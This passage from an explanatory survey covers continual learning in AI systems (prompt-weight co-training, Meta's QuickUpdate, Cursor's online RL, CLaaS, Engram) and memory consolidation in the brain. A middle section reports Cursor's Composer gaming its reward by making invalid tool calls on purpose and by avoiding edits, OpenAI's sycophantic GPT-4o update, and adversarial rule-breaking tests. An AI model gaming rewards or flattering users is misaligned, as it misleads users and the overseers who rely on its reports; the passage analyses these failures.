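A different combination needs no new kind of network. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, treats the prompt as the fast part of the system and the ordinary weights as the slow part. Its method repeats the following cycle:

1. The current model attempts some problems with several different prompts.
2. A second language model reads the failed attempts and suggests small edits to the prompts.
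3. The method keeps four or eight prompts that do well on different problems.
4. The model attempts each problem with all of these prompts, and reinforcement learning updates the weights. After six updates, the cycle starts again.

The table compares this with reinforcement learning on the weights alone. Final accuracy is the level at which a curve fitted to each training run flattens out.

| Task | Final accuracy, weights only | Final accuracy, prompts and weights | Reduction in steps to match the best weights-only result |
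|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting program output | 43.0% | 47.4% | 3.0 times fewer |
| Mathematics | 46.4% | 49.2% | 1.4 times fewer |
| Checking claims | 17.3% | 25.0% | 3.0 times fewer |

Each step takes longer because the search for prompts needs its own attempts. On program output, a step took twice as long, so the actual time saved was about a third. Alternating between optimising the prompt and training the weights also matters, since optimising the prompt once and then training the weights worked no better than training the weights alone. For a model with 32 billion weights, the advantage on the claim-checking task was 2.4 points, about the same as for the smaller model under the same conditions.

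The combined method also left the model better able to learn something new. After training on mathematics with weights alone, the model could not learn to check claims, and its accuracy fell to almost zero within 40 steps. After combined training, it learned nearly as well as an untrained copy. The difference was much smaller when the earlier subject was physics, at 24.2% with the combined method against 19.9% with weights alone. In another test, where the task changed every 200 steps, the combined method gained 21.3 points on the second task and weights-only training gained 2.6.

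*Learning, Fast and Slow* explains these results by how far the weights move. The prompt holds much of the task-specific information, so the model's outputs stay closer to those of the original model, with up to 70% less KL divergence at the same accuracy. The paper takes this as a sign of less forgetting, in line with Shenfeld and colleagues' findings. The direct evidence is weaker, because both methods did about equally well on benchmarks outside the training task. The weights also come to depend on the prompt. On the program output task, the model scored 43.1% with the prompt and 25.1% without it, compared with 38.1% for the model trained without optimised prompts.

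Each weight update used at least 256 graded attempts, so the method as it stands is not online learning. Dividing learning between the prompt and the weights could still suit the bank's assistant. The new withdrawal limit could go into its prompt straight away, and weight updates could be kept for skills that the bank can test on thousands of past cases.

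## Models that are updated while people use them

Some companies already change a model's weights many times a day while people use it. This is most common in recommendation systems, which choose the adverts, videos or products that a website shows. These systems have an easier task than the bank's assistant. Every recommendation produces a training example, because the person either clicks or doesn't, and nobody has to check the example for accuracy. A bad recommendation usually does little harm, and the model can forget interests people no longer have.

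### Meta's recommendation models

*QuickUpdate* (Matam, Ramezani et al., 2024) describes how Meta keeps its models up to date. One group of machines trains continuously on incoming data, while hundreds of servers around the world answer requests with a recent copy of the model. For one large model, a seven-hour-old copy was more than 0.6% less accurate than a fresh one. That is a large loss by Meta's standards, since its engineers must keep the loss from compressing these models below 0.01%.

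The main difficulty is sending the weights to the servers. The models take up terabytes, and over 99% of that is tables that hold one row of weights for each user, video or other item. Ten minutes of training changes 58% of the model. Sending all the changes every ten minutes would take about 3.5 times as much bandwidth as sending a full copy every hour.

QuickUpdate sends only the most important rows. The training machines keep a running measure of how large each row's gradients have been, and the system picks the rows where this measure has changed most since the last update. In one test, sending 10% of the rows gained as much accuracy as sending the whole model. Picking the rows where the measure was highest, rather than where it had changed most, achieved only 70% of that gain.

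The rows the system leaves out gradually become outdated, so it also sends a full copy from time to time. Accuracy loss stayed within the 0.01% limit for at least ten hours with 10% updates and for about six hours with 5% updates. Overall, QuickUpdate reduced bandwidth by a factor of more than 13.

The tables also limit interference. Training on one person's clicks mainly changes the rows for that person and for the items they saw, although everyone shares the small remaining layers. An ordinary language model doesn't have a separate row for each fact, such as the bank's withdrawal limit.

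### Cursor's Tab and Composer

Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, trains language models on its users' reactions. Its Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, suggesting changes that programmers can accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

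0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before but had fewer bad ones to ignore.

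In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Developers usually train such models in simulated programming environments, which reproduce the computer well but not the person using it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, use real users instead, in the following cycle:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version.
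2. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, the new version replaces the old one.

The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues do not report margins of error or how many cycles produced them.

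This method trains the model frequently on batches of data pooled from many users, which differs from learning from each event. If a programmer writes a 100-token correction and the cycle collects two billion tokens, the correction is one part in 20 million of the data. The programmer cannot see any effect until the next version, and probably won't then unless many other people reacted the same way. The rewards are also so noisy that training makes progress only with large batches. The method can improve general habits, such as how often Composer makes edits that people keep, but it is poorly suited to teaching the model one company's withdrawal limit.

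The short cycle also keeps the data fresh, since attempts by older versions of the model are less useful for reinforcement learning.

### How Composer exploited its rewards

Composer twice learned to get higher rewards without doing better work. It often has to use tools, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the request to a tool was invalid. Training therefore penalised failed attempts but not invalid requests, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on purpose on tasks where it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

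In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask the user to clarify the task instead of making a risky edit. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. Tab has a similar incentive to do nothing when it would probably be wrong, and Cursor wants Tab to behave that way. But someone who asks Composer for a change eventually needs it, and the reward never began to favour making the change. The proportion of responses with edits fell until Cursor noticed the trend and adjusted the reward.

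Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because people who need working code complain, whereas a simulation records a higher score. This is true of exploits that users notice and dislike. Simulated training also remains important at Cursor. The company trained the later Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and this also led to unexpected reward exploits.

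### CLaaS learns from 100 scenarios

CLaaS, which Fallah and colleagues presented in June 2026, comes closer to online learning. The system runs behind an ordinary chat interface. One processor runs Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to answer requests, while another trains an adapter for it. Once the system has stored at least 32 recent responses, it repeatedly draws 32 at random and uses them to update the adapter. The server loads each update without stopping. An update takes 5 to 10 seconds and a conversation takes 30 to 60, so training easily keeps up.

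Fallah and colleagues tested CLaaS on 100 scenarios in which the model had to obey several rules at once, while another model tried to trick it into breaking one. The attacker had up to three attempts per scenario and adapted after each. A program checked every response against the rules. The scenarios came in five groups of 20, and the researchers tested the model on all 100 scenarios after each group. The table shows how often the model resisted the attacks.

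| Method | Later groups, before training on them | All groups, at the end | Points lost on earlier groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | not measured | 27.2% | not measured |
| Feedback kept in the prompt | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 43.9% | 8.3 |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 |

The first column of results is the best evidence of learning, because by the end the model had already practised on every scenario. Self-distillation did much better in that column than the other two training methods. Its teacher receives the checker's written feedback, while the other methods use only whether a response passed.

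The comparison with prompting is less conclusive. The prompt held at most 20,000 tokens of feedback and left out the model's earlier responses. A larger model might also have made better use of the prompt. Fallah and colleagues measured forgetting only on other scenarios of the same kind, so the model may have lost unrelated abilities.

Fallah and colleagues call the system a prototype, and it depends on conditions that a bank would find hard to meet. A program can check whether a response reveals a secret word, but not whether the clerk is right about the new limit. The step size also had to be right, because the model's performance collapsed within one or two groups (20 to 40 scenarios) if it was too large. The researchers could try several values and start again, but in a live service the failures would have affected users.

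### Engram's plans and results

Engram, which launched in June 2026 with $98 million in funding, aims to give each team a model that keeps training on that team's work. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, co-founders Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin say they train adapters on a team's documents and conversations. They expect this to save computation, because the model does not have to reread that material for every question. Lin also led the research on sparse memory finetuning.

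Engram (2026) announced that its models match or outperform leading models while using up to 100 times fewer tokens, but gave no benchmark results. Notion, which is testing the models, reported a tenfold reduction in tokens and quality close to that of leading models. Engram's work with Microsoft 365 was still a pilot in late August, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*. In its launch announcement, Engram promises a "continuously improving memory" but does not say how often the weights change.

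Biderman, one of Engram's co-founders, called the choice between storing knowledge in the weights and looking it up "an unsolved problem". In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Scaling Compute on Context* (2026), co-founder Jack Morris reported that more training and more generated data eventually stopped helping in the company's early experiments. He also showed a curve on which the model's understanding kept improving with more computation, but the curve represented the company's goal rather than measured results.

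*Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup* reports that another startup, Trajectory, already has customers but updates their models only once a week. Trajectory hopes to update them daily.

### Tests apply to the weights that testers ran

Each update to a model after its safety tests makes the test results less reliable. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to explain how to exploit a security flaw. Many users who object are security professionals or annoyed developers with a legitimate reason to ask. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it may gradually start giving in to anyone who objects, even though nobody set out to attack it.

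With QuickUpdate, Meta's servers replace rows of weights while they continue to answer requests, so some requests use a mixture of old and new rows that nobody has tested. Matam and colleagues found that this did not reduce accuracy. That is enough reassurance for adverts, but it would be less reassuring for a model that has to refuse dangerous requests.

### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Its training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but the model was not learning online, because OpenAI had trained and tested it before release.

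*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) concluded that several changes had probably combined to make the model sycophantic. Together they weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check, and user ratings can favour agreeable answers. For example, the main reward might give an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. The honest answer then wins by 0.74 to 0.64 if user ratings make up 20% of the total, but loses by 0.70 to 0.65 if they make up 50%.

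The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. This is an important exception to Cursor's argument that real users expose cheating, because people may give a thumbs-up to praise they haven't earned, whereas programmers dislike code that doesn't work. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

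The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous weights, which took about 24 hours.

The problem lasted about five days from first release to full rollback. In that time, a company that updated its model every five hours could have released 24 versions, each trained on reactions to the one before. To undo the problem, the company would have had to find the last good version rather than go back just one, and discard the data collected since then, along with anything useful the model had learned from them.

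### What safeguards cost in time

Cursor fits its tests into the five-hour cycle, but tests catch only the problems that someone thought to look for. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the metrics are good. It also plans to let volunteers try some models before release. These measures make a repeat less likely, but people need time to use a model and judge it.

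How long an A/B test takes depends on how many people use the model. Suppose 10% of conversations lead to a dissatisfied reply, and a new version reduces that rate by 3.13%, as in Cursor's test, to about 9.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the operator needs about 140,000 conversations with each version. A service with ten million conversations a day can collect them in about 40 minutes, while a bank's assistant with 2,000 a day would need 140 days. Even the larger service would need longer to detect problems that appear only after several days of use.

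Adapters make it quicker to undo a bad update. In a system like CLaaS, the operator can remove the adapter and return to the tested model almost at once. The Oxford initiative similarly suggests separating a stable part of the model, which holds safe behaviour, from a part that learns. But the adapter also affects the model's answers, so it can weaken a refusal without changing the weights that produced that refusal.

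The initiative also proposes limiting how far a model may drift from the version that testers approved, and testing the model again if it passes that limit. An operator could keep a frozen copy of the approved model, put the same 1,000 questions to both after each update and calculate the average KL divergence between their answers. This would take little time, but it is hard to choose a useful limit. The clerk's correction produces a divergence of about 4.5 on one question, which adds only 0.0045 to the average. A change from a 99% chance of refusing a dangerous request to a 99% chance of complying would add the same amount. The operator would therefore have to look at the answers that changed, and someone would have to decide which changes were right.

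## Two memory systems and replay in the brain

Unlike a neural network, an animal's brain can't be replaced with a newly trained version every few months. The animal has to learn from single events while it goes on using what it already knows. According to the most influential theory of how mammals do this, they have two memory systems, one that learns fast and one that learns slowly. The theory draws heavily on the case of a man who lost most of his fast-learning system.

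### Patient H.M.

Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until he died in 2008, had severe epilepsy that drugs did not control. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both of Molaison's temporal lobes. In *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, Scoville and Milner (1957) estimated that such operations destroyed the front two-thirds of the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each temporal lobe, along with nearby areas such as the amygdala.

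The operation relieved H.M.'s seizures, but he could no longer form lasting memories of events. He could keep information in mind for only a few minutes. He could not recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom. He also lost some memories from before the operation. Neylan (2000), in *Memory and the Medial Temporal Lobe*, reports that his memory was intact for events more than 19 months before surgery, but *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* mentions that he had forgotten the death of his favourite uncle three years earlier. His older memories seemed unharmed, as did his language and general knowledge.

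H.M. could still learn skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he didn't remember having done the task before. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that someone explained the task to him every time, so his success also depended on facts he had just heard.

If old memories survive without most of the hippocampus, the brain must store them somewhere else. The most likely place is the neocortex, the folded outer layer that handles perception, language and much of reasoning. One patient with damage to several areas is weak evidence, but animal experiments can control both the damage and its timing. In 1992, Jeansok Kim and Michael Fanselow put rats in a box and gave them electric shocks, each paired with a tone, then damaged the hippocampus after different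 delays. Rats that had the operation within a day showed no sign of remembering the box, while those that had it weeks later remembered it much better. All the rats still feared the tone.

Since rats with older memories did better, something outside the hippocampus must have strengthened the memory after it formed, a process neuroscientists call consolidation. The result rules out a simpler explanation, in which the brain makes two copies at once and the one in the hippocampus fades sooner. If that were true, the remaining copy would only get weaker with time, and rats with older memories would do no better.

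### The argument for two systems

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, asked why the brain doesn't store everything in the neocortex straight away. Their answer starts with a small network designed by David Rumelhart. It receives a thing and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", and has to produce the right completions, here "grow", "move" and "fly". McClelland and colleagues trained it on facts about plants and animals, going through all of them 500 times.

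Each thing has its own input unit, so nothing in the input shows that a robin resembles a canary. The network learned to represent them similarly because they require similar answers, and this let it generalise. When Rumelhart taught it that a sparrow is a bird, mixing this fact in with the old ones, it also correctly answered other questions about sparrows when the answer was the same for robins and canaries.

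Such shared representations take many small steps to learn. The best change to one weight depends on all the others, so large simultaneous changes can undo each other. Large steps also make a learner overreact to single experiences, as in the echo canceller. With a step size of 0.5, seeing one penguin would halve a learner's estimate of the share of birds that can fly.

But animals also need to act on single events. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, give the example of an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole. It should avoid that place from then on, without needing repeated encounters to learn to do so.

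McClelland and colleagues argue that one network can't do both jobs well. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus stores an event at once, using patterns of activity that overlap little with those for other events. It then reactivates the memory repeatedly, and the neocortex changes its connections a little each time. Between these repetitions, the neocortex processes other experiences, so it learns the new material interleaved with the old.

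The two-system account explains why H.M. lost recent memories but kept old ones, and why he could still learn skills through practice. It doesn't prove that every good learner needs two systems. A single network can also be made to forget less, as French's sparse networks were, but those networks generalised worse. McClelland and colleagues acknowledge that one could keep looking for a single network that avoids this trade-off, but they take the existence of amnesia as a sign that mammals solved the problem by dividing the work between two systems.

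### The penguin simulation

To show what happens without this division, McClelland and colleagues taught Rumelhart's trained network about penguins, which are birds that can swim but not fly. They used two methods with the same step size. In focused learning, they trained the network repeatedly on only the penguin facts. In interleaved learning, they added the penguin facts to the original training set and continued training on all of it.

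Focused learning was faster, but the network began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers about other birds got much worse, while its answers about fish got slightly better because fish can do the same things as penguins. With interleaved learning, the network needed more presentations of the penguin, but it eventually learned the right answers with barely any harm to its other answers. It gradually adjusted how it represented other birds to accommodate one that doesn't fly.

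The clerk's correction is like the penguin because it contradicts something the bank's assistant has already learned. In the simulation, however, the researchers could mix in the complete set of old facts. The hippocampus holds no such set, and H.M. kept his older knowledge after losing most of his hippocampus. The simulation therefore shows why interleaving helps, but not where the brain gets its old examples.

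McClelland and colleagues also mention evidence of focused learning in real brains. According to the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich, highly repetitive hand movements can make neurons in the sensory cortex lose their distinct responses and so cause a loss of coordination. Practising a mixture of exercises can correct this in both monkeys and people. The paper's only source for this is a personal communication, and training a movement is different from learning a fact.

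### Replay in sleeping animals

The hippocampus could repeat its memories during rest and sleep. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 neurons at once in CA1, a part of the rat hippocampus. Many neurons there are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location. Neurons that fired together while a rat explored also tended to fire together afterwards, while it rested or slept in a different apparatus. This pattern was missing from the sleep before exploring, so the experience must have produced it. The recordings do not show that the rats needed this pattern to remember.

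Much of this reactivation happens during sharp-wave ripples, bursts of activity that last about a tenth of a second. According to Kumaran and colleagues, the neurons fire in the same order as before but about 20 times faster, so replaying a two-second run takes 0.1 seconds. This speed brings their signals close enough together to strengthen connections, and lets the brain repeat one event many times in a single sleep.

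Researchers have to interfere with ripples to find out whether they matter for memory. Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues did this in 2009 with rats learning where to find food in an eight-arm maze. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* describes how, while the rats slept after training, the equipment detected each ripple and cut it short with an electrical pulse. Control rats received pulses outside ripples. The rats without normal ripples learned more slowly and consistently did worse.

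This is causal evidence, because the only planned difference was the timing of the pulses. But a pulse stops all the activity in a ripple, so the experiment can't show that the rats needed replay of the maze in particular. *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* cites further causal evidence from an experiment in which prolonging ripples improved memory.

Not all ripples seem to be necessary. They also occur in waking animals, and interrupting these waking ripples did not stop rats from memorising places in tasks where the locations kept changing (Deceuninck, Kloosterman and de la Prida, 2024, *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*).

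### Recent and older memories

If the sleeping brain reactivates both new and old memories, it needs to keep them from interfering. It could do this by interleaving them at random. In *Sleep microstructure organizes memory replay*, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by recording large groups of hippocampal neurons and measuring pupil size in sleeping mice. During non-REM sleep, which includes deep sleep, the pupils repeatedly shrank and widened. Recent experiences dominated replay when the pupils were small, and older memories dominated when they were wide.

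Interrupting ripples while the pupils were small impaired the recall of recent memories, so ripples in this phase help the mice remember recent events. Interrupting them while the pupils were wide had no effect on behaviour. Replaying older memories may still be useful, because a well-established memory might easily survive some disturbed sleep. Chang and colleagues did not test whether mixing the two kinds of replay increases interference, so the idea that separating them protects memories remains an interpretation.

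The brain seems to alternate between new and old material in short blocks, so the findings are evidence against random shuffling but not against interleaving. *Hippocampal Ripple Diversity organises Neuronal Reactivation Dynamics in the Offline Brain* (2025) suggests that new and old material are separated even at the level of single ripples. One type of ripple carried patterns from recent waking hours and kept them stable, while another carried older patterns and gradually updated them.

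### Reactivation in people

Evidence from individual human neurons is rare because it requires electrodes inside the brain. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) studied 17 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes for medical reasons. Among 1,415 neurons and small clusters of neurons, they found 86 concept cells, which respond both to a picture of a particular person or thing and to its written name.

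The researchers then wrote a simple story for each patient, using 6 to 12 pictures that the patient's neurons responded to. The patients learned the story in the evening, recalled it several times, and then slept. During deep sleep, neurons that represented parts of the story became active together, particularly in ripples, but they did not fire in the order of the story.

Niediek and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference from rats. A rat's place cells can take on locations in a new maze in an order in which they already tended to fire. A human concept cell already represents a particular person before the story begins, so its existing links have nothing to do with the plot. The patients still remembered the correct order the next morning, with 94% of the items right, so neurons apparently don't have to repeat a sequence during sleep for a person to remember it. The study can't show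 whether the reactivation helped, because the researchers didn't interfere with it and almost every patient remembered almost everything.

### Learning quickly from existing knowledge

The theory originally implied that the neocortex absorbs new memories slowly. Some patients with hippocampal damage have lost memories from the 15 years or more before the damage, which suggested that consolidation can take that long. In 2007, Dorothy Tse and colleagues found a case of much faster consolidation.

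Kumaran and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats learned that each of six flavours indicated where food was hidden in an arena. A rat that tasted banana in the start box, for example, had to go to one particular spot. Learning the six pairs took several weeks. The rats then learned two new pairs after a single exposure to each. When the researchers removed the hippocampus two days later, the rats still remembered the new pairs. Rats that had trained in one arena did not learn new pairs this quickly in an unfamiliar one. The rats therefore seemed to have learned a framework, or schema, that made new associations easy to add.

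McClelland replied in 2013 using the same kind of network as in the penguin simulation, but he also taught it about a new bird that could fly. The network learned about this bird quickly and without disturbing older knowledge, while a new bird that could swim but not fly still required slow, interleaved training. The step size was the same for both birds, but the weights changed more for the flying bird, which fitted what the network already knew.

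A network with two weights in a row shows how this can happen. Suppose the output is b × a, where a connects a new bird to the network's general idea of a bird, and b connects that idea to "can fly". The new weight a starts at 0, and the output should be 1. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises a by 0.1 × b. If the network has not yet learned much about birds and b is 0.1, the output rises by only 0.001. If b is already 1, the network only has to link the new bird to existing knowledge, and the output rises by 0.1, a hundred times as much.

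Kumaran and colleagues therefore revised the theory to say that slow learning is necessary only for information that conflicts with what the neocortex already knows, and that how fast the neocortex learns depends on that knowledge. This explains the general pattern in Tse's results, but the simulation matches the experiment only loosely. Knowledge about birds can be used to predict that a new one can fly, but a rat that knows where banana leads can't use that to predict where nutmeg will lead. The rats' schema could have included the rule that flavours indicate places and a map of those places, but they still had to learn each new pair.

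Tse's rats also needed a working hippocampus to learn the new pairs. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus may have replayed the pairs many times soon after learning. *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* (Bhattarai and Dragoi, 2026) tested this idea in a similar task. Rats learned six pairs of flavours and places in an eight-arm maze over six to eight weeks. The researchers then assigned new flavours to three or all six of the places. The rats learned the new pairs in 1.08 sessions on average, compared with 16.25 for the original pairs. Each session included only three attempts per pair.

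The improvement usually appeared after the rats had rested or slept. In a second group of four rats, Bhattarai and Dragoi used pulses to interrupt ripples during these breaks. The rats then failed to learn the new pairs, even after two more sessions, but still remembered the pairs that had not changed. When the pulses came 0.2 seconds later and left the ripples intact, the rats learned as quickly as before. The effect of interrupting ripples also disappeared after a night without interruptions, and the rats did well on the new pairs the next day.

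So ripples during the break appear to be necessary for this fast learning, even when a schema exists. The evidence that the new pairs moved quickly into the cortex is weaker because it is correlational. Two days after learning, activity in the prefrontal cortex reflected the new pairs more than it had at first. Tse's experiment provides stronger evidence of this move, because the rats remembered the pairs without a hippocampus.

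Researchers have also looked for fast learning in people whose hippocampus is damaged. In some studies, these patients learned the name of an unfamiliar animal by working out which of two pictures the name must refer to, but other studies failed to reproduce this. So it is uncertain whether the human neocortex can learn an arbitrary new fact quickly without the hippocampus.

Under the revised theory, the bank's assistant should easily learn about a new savings account that works like the existing ones. The new withdrawal limit fits the idea that accounts have limits, but it contradicts the old number, so learning it would still require fast storage outside the shared weights or careful interleaving.

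### Replay without the hippocampus

H.M.'s mirror drawing had already suggested that skills use a different system, but many researchers still thought that the hippocampus coordinates the consolidation of all kinds of memory during sleep, including skills. Thompson, Rollik and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus*, using mice that had to poke their noses into five holes in the right order.

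While the mice slept, neurons in their striatum, a deep brain region important for habits and movements, replayed sequences from the task. Seven mice with severe damage to the hippocampus on both sides learned the task as well as six undamaged mice. The researchers recorded the striatum in three mice with such damage and found no major differences in replay. This is causal evidence that neither the skill nor its replay depends on the hippocampus.

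The role of this replay is less clear. After training, Thompson and colleagues gave the mice a drug in the striatum that blocks a receptor involved in changing connections between neurons, and early learners did worse the next day. This shows that changes after practice matter, but the drug did not specifically block replay. The link between replay and improvement is only a correlation. The mice improved more when replay ran forwards and used the neurons that took part most reliably in the task, but the amount of replay did not predict improvement.

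The brain therefore has more than one system that replays experience, and the hippocampus doesn't run all of them. Although "two systems" is a simplification, this fits the idea of complementary systems, since McClelland and colleagues had already suggested that skills build up slowly outside the hippocampus.

### How replay differs from a replay buffer

Kumaran, quoted by R&D World, compares the hippocampus with the replay buffer of game-playing networks such as DQN. Both keep a run of similar events from dominating learning, but they differ in what they store, how they select it and how much they alter it.

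A basic buffer keeps exact records until newer ones replace them. McClelland and colleagues think the hippocampus stores something closer to a summary, a compressed pattern that can prompt the neocortex to recreate most of the original activity. These summaries fade, and if one fades before the neocortex has learned the details, the person remembers only what the event had in common with others. For example, someone may remember that they once missed a train to Leeds, but not the date or the platform. Kumaran and colleagues also mention evidence that some detailed memories depend on the hippocampus for as long as they last.

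The brain can also use these memories before the neocortex has absorbed them. People who see object A with object B, and later B with C, can work out that A and C are linked, and doing so involves the hippocampus. In the original theory, the neocortex did this kind of generalising. Kumaran and colleagues propose that the two memories remain separate but activate each other, as A brings back B and B brings back C. Language models similarly combine two statements in their prompt more easily than two facts in their weights.

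A basic buffer gives every stored step the same chance of selection, but the brain appears to favour some experiences. Rats replay routes to rewards more often, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest that surprising or frightening events also get priority. Suppose a child has met 200 friendly dogs and one aggressive one. If the child's brain replayed every meeting equally often, the aggressive dog would make up 0.5% of the replays. If it replayed that meeting 50 times as often as each of the others, the share would be 20%. This could teach the child to be careful, but Kumaran and colleagues warn that repeatedly reactivating the memory of one terrible event may contribute to post-traumatic stress disorder.

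*Human hippocampal replay during rest prioritizes weakly learned information* found that people resting while awake replayed items more when they had learned them less well. They later remembered the replayed items better, though the paper stresses that this correlation does not prove that replay was the cause. Favouring weak or surprising memories could help an online learner decide what to practise, but an error in the data can be just as surprising as a real change.

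A replay buffer also returns each step as it was stored. Hippocampal replay, by contrast, can run backwards, join parts of different routes into a shortcut the rat has never taken, or cover places the rat has seen but not visited. Kumaran and colleagues connect this flexibility to planning and imagination as well as memory. It makes replay more useful than a recording, but it also means the neocortex doesn't train on an exact copy of the past.

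That may help explain how the brain interleaves new facts with old ones that the hippocampus no longer holds. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus could mix a new memory with other recent ones, or with related ones it retrieves. They also suggest that the neocortex could instead produce activity that reflects what it already knows, so the brain would need no stored examples.

*Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* tested something like the last possibility in a simulated brain network. The network learned a sequence and then its reverse, using the same neurons, so training on the second gradually erased the first. During a simulated sleep phase, both sequences reappeared spontaneously, and each came to rely on its own connections. Afterwards the network performed both sequences better, and at least as well as with interleaved training, without access to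 the original examples. But sleep had to begin before the new training had completely erased the old sequence.

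## Synapses, sparse activity and local learning rules in the brain

Replay protects old memories by repeating them. The brain may also do less damage to them when it learns something new. Some synapses, the connections between neurons, seem to resist change once they hold a memory, and each experience activates only some of the brain's neurons. Synapses also change in response to nearby signals, and they store information where the brain uses it.

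### Spines that outlast the training

In the cortex, most excitatory synapses (those that make the receiving neuron more likely to fire) sit on dendritic spines. These are tiny bumps on the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. Bigger spines usually have stronger synapses, so researchers can follow learning by repeatedly imaging the same spines in a living animal.

In *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories*, Yang, Pan and Gan (2009) trained mice to run on an accelerating rotating rod. Two days of training increased the formation of new spines in the motor cortex by about 5–7% of the total number of spines. Running on a slow rod had no such effect. Further practice at the same task produced no extra spines, but learning to run backwards did.

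More than three quarters of the new spines disappeared within two weeks. The mice that had kept the most spines from the first two days ran best after a week, with a correlation of 0.93. The total number of new spines was almost unrelated to skill. *Rapid formation and selective stabilization of synapses for enduring motor memories* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2009) also found that learning a movement selectively stabilises new synapses.

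However, skill correlated just as strongly with the loss of old spines, at 0.94. Learning therefore seems to remove existing connections as well as add new ones. Mice that trained at one month old still had the skill at four months, even though they had lost about 30% of their original spines by then.

The evidence that new spines last for life is weaker. In the motor cortex, only 2 of 42 new spines remained after three months, so the true survival rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 16%. By fitting curves to more data, Yang and colleagues estimated that 0.8% of each day's new spines last more than six years on average, about twice a mouse's lifespan. Two days of learning would then leave around two million spines at the end of the mouse's life, or 0.04% of the total.

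Spines in the hippocampus are less durable, lasting for weeks. Neuroscience News' *Synapses Last as Long as the Memories They Hold* describes this as roughly how long mice remember events. This fits the theory that the hippocampus stores events temporarily while the cortex learns them. Researchers only partly understand what determines how long a spine lasts, according to *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus*.

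### Erasing a skill with light

In 2015, Akiko Hayashi-Takagi, Haruo Kasai and colleagues tested whether spines hold a learned skill or are only correlated with it. They used a protein that collects in newly grown or enlarged spines and shrinks them under blue light. The University of Tokyo's *Labeling and erasing synaptic memory traces in the brain* describes how they trained mice on a motor task and then shone the light on the motor cortex. The mice lost the improvement they had gained from training.

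The effect was specific, since the mice could still do a different task they had learned earlier, according to the review *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution*. Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi (2017) report in *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* that two motor tasks strengthened largely different spines. The UNC School of Medicine reports that the marked spines were concentrated in 10–20% of the neurons, with about 100 in each.

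This is good causal evidence that a skill depends on particular synapses. But the light can only destroy spines, so the experiment can't show that restoring them would bring the skill back.

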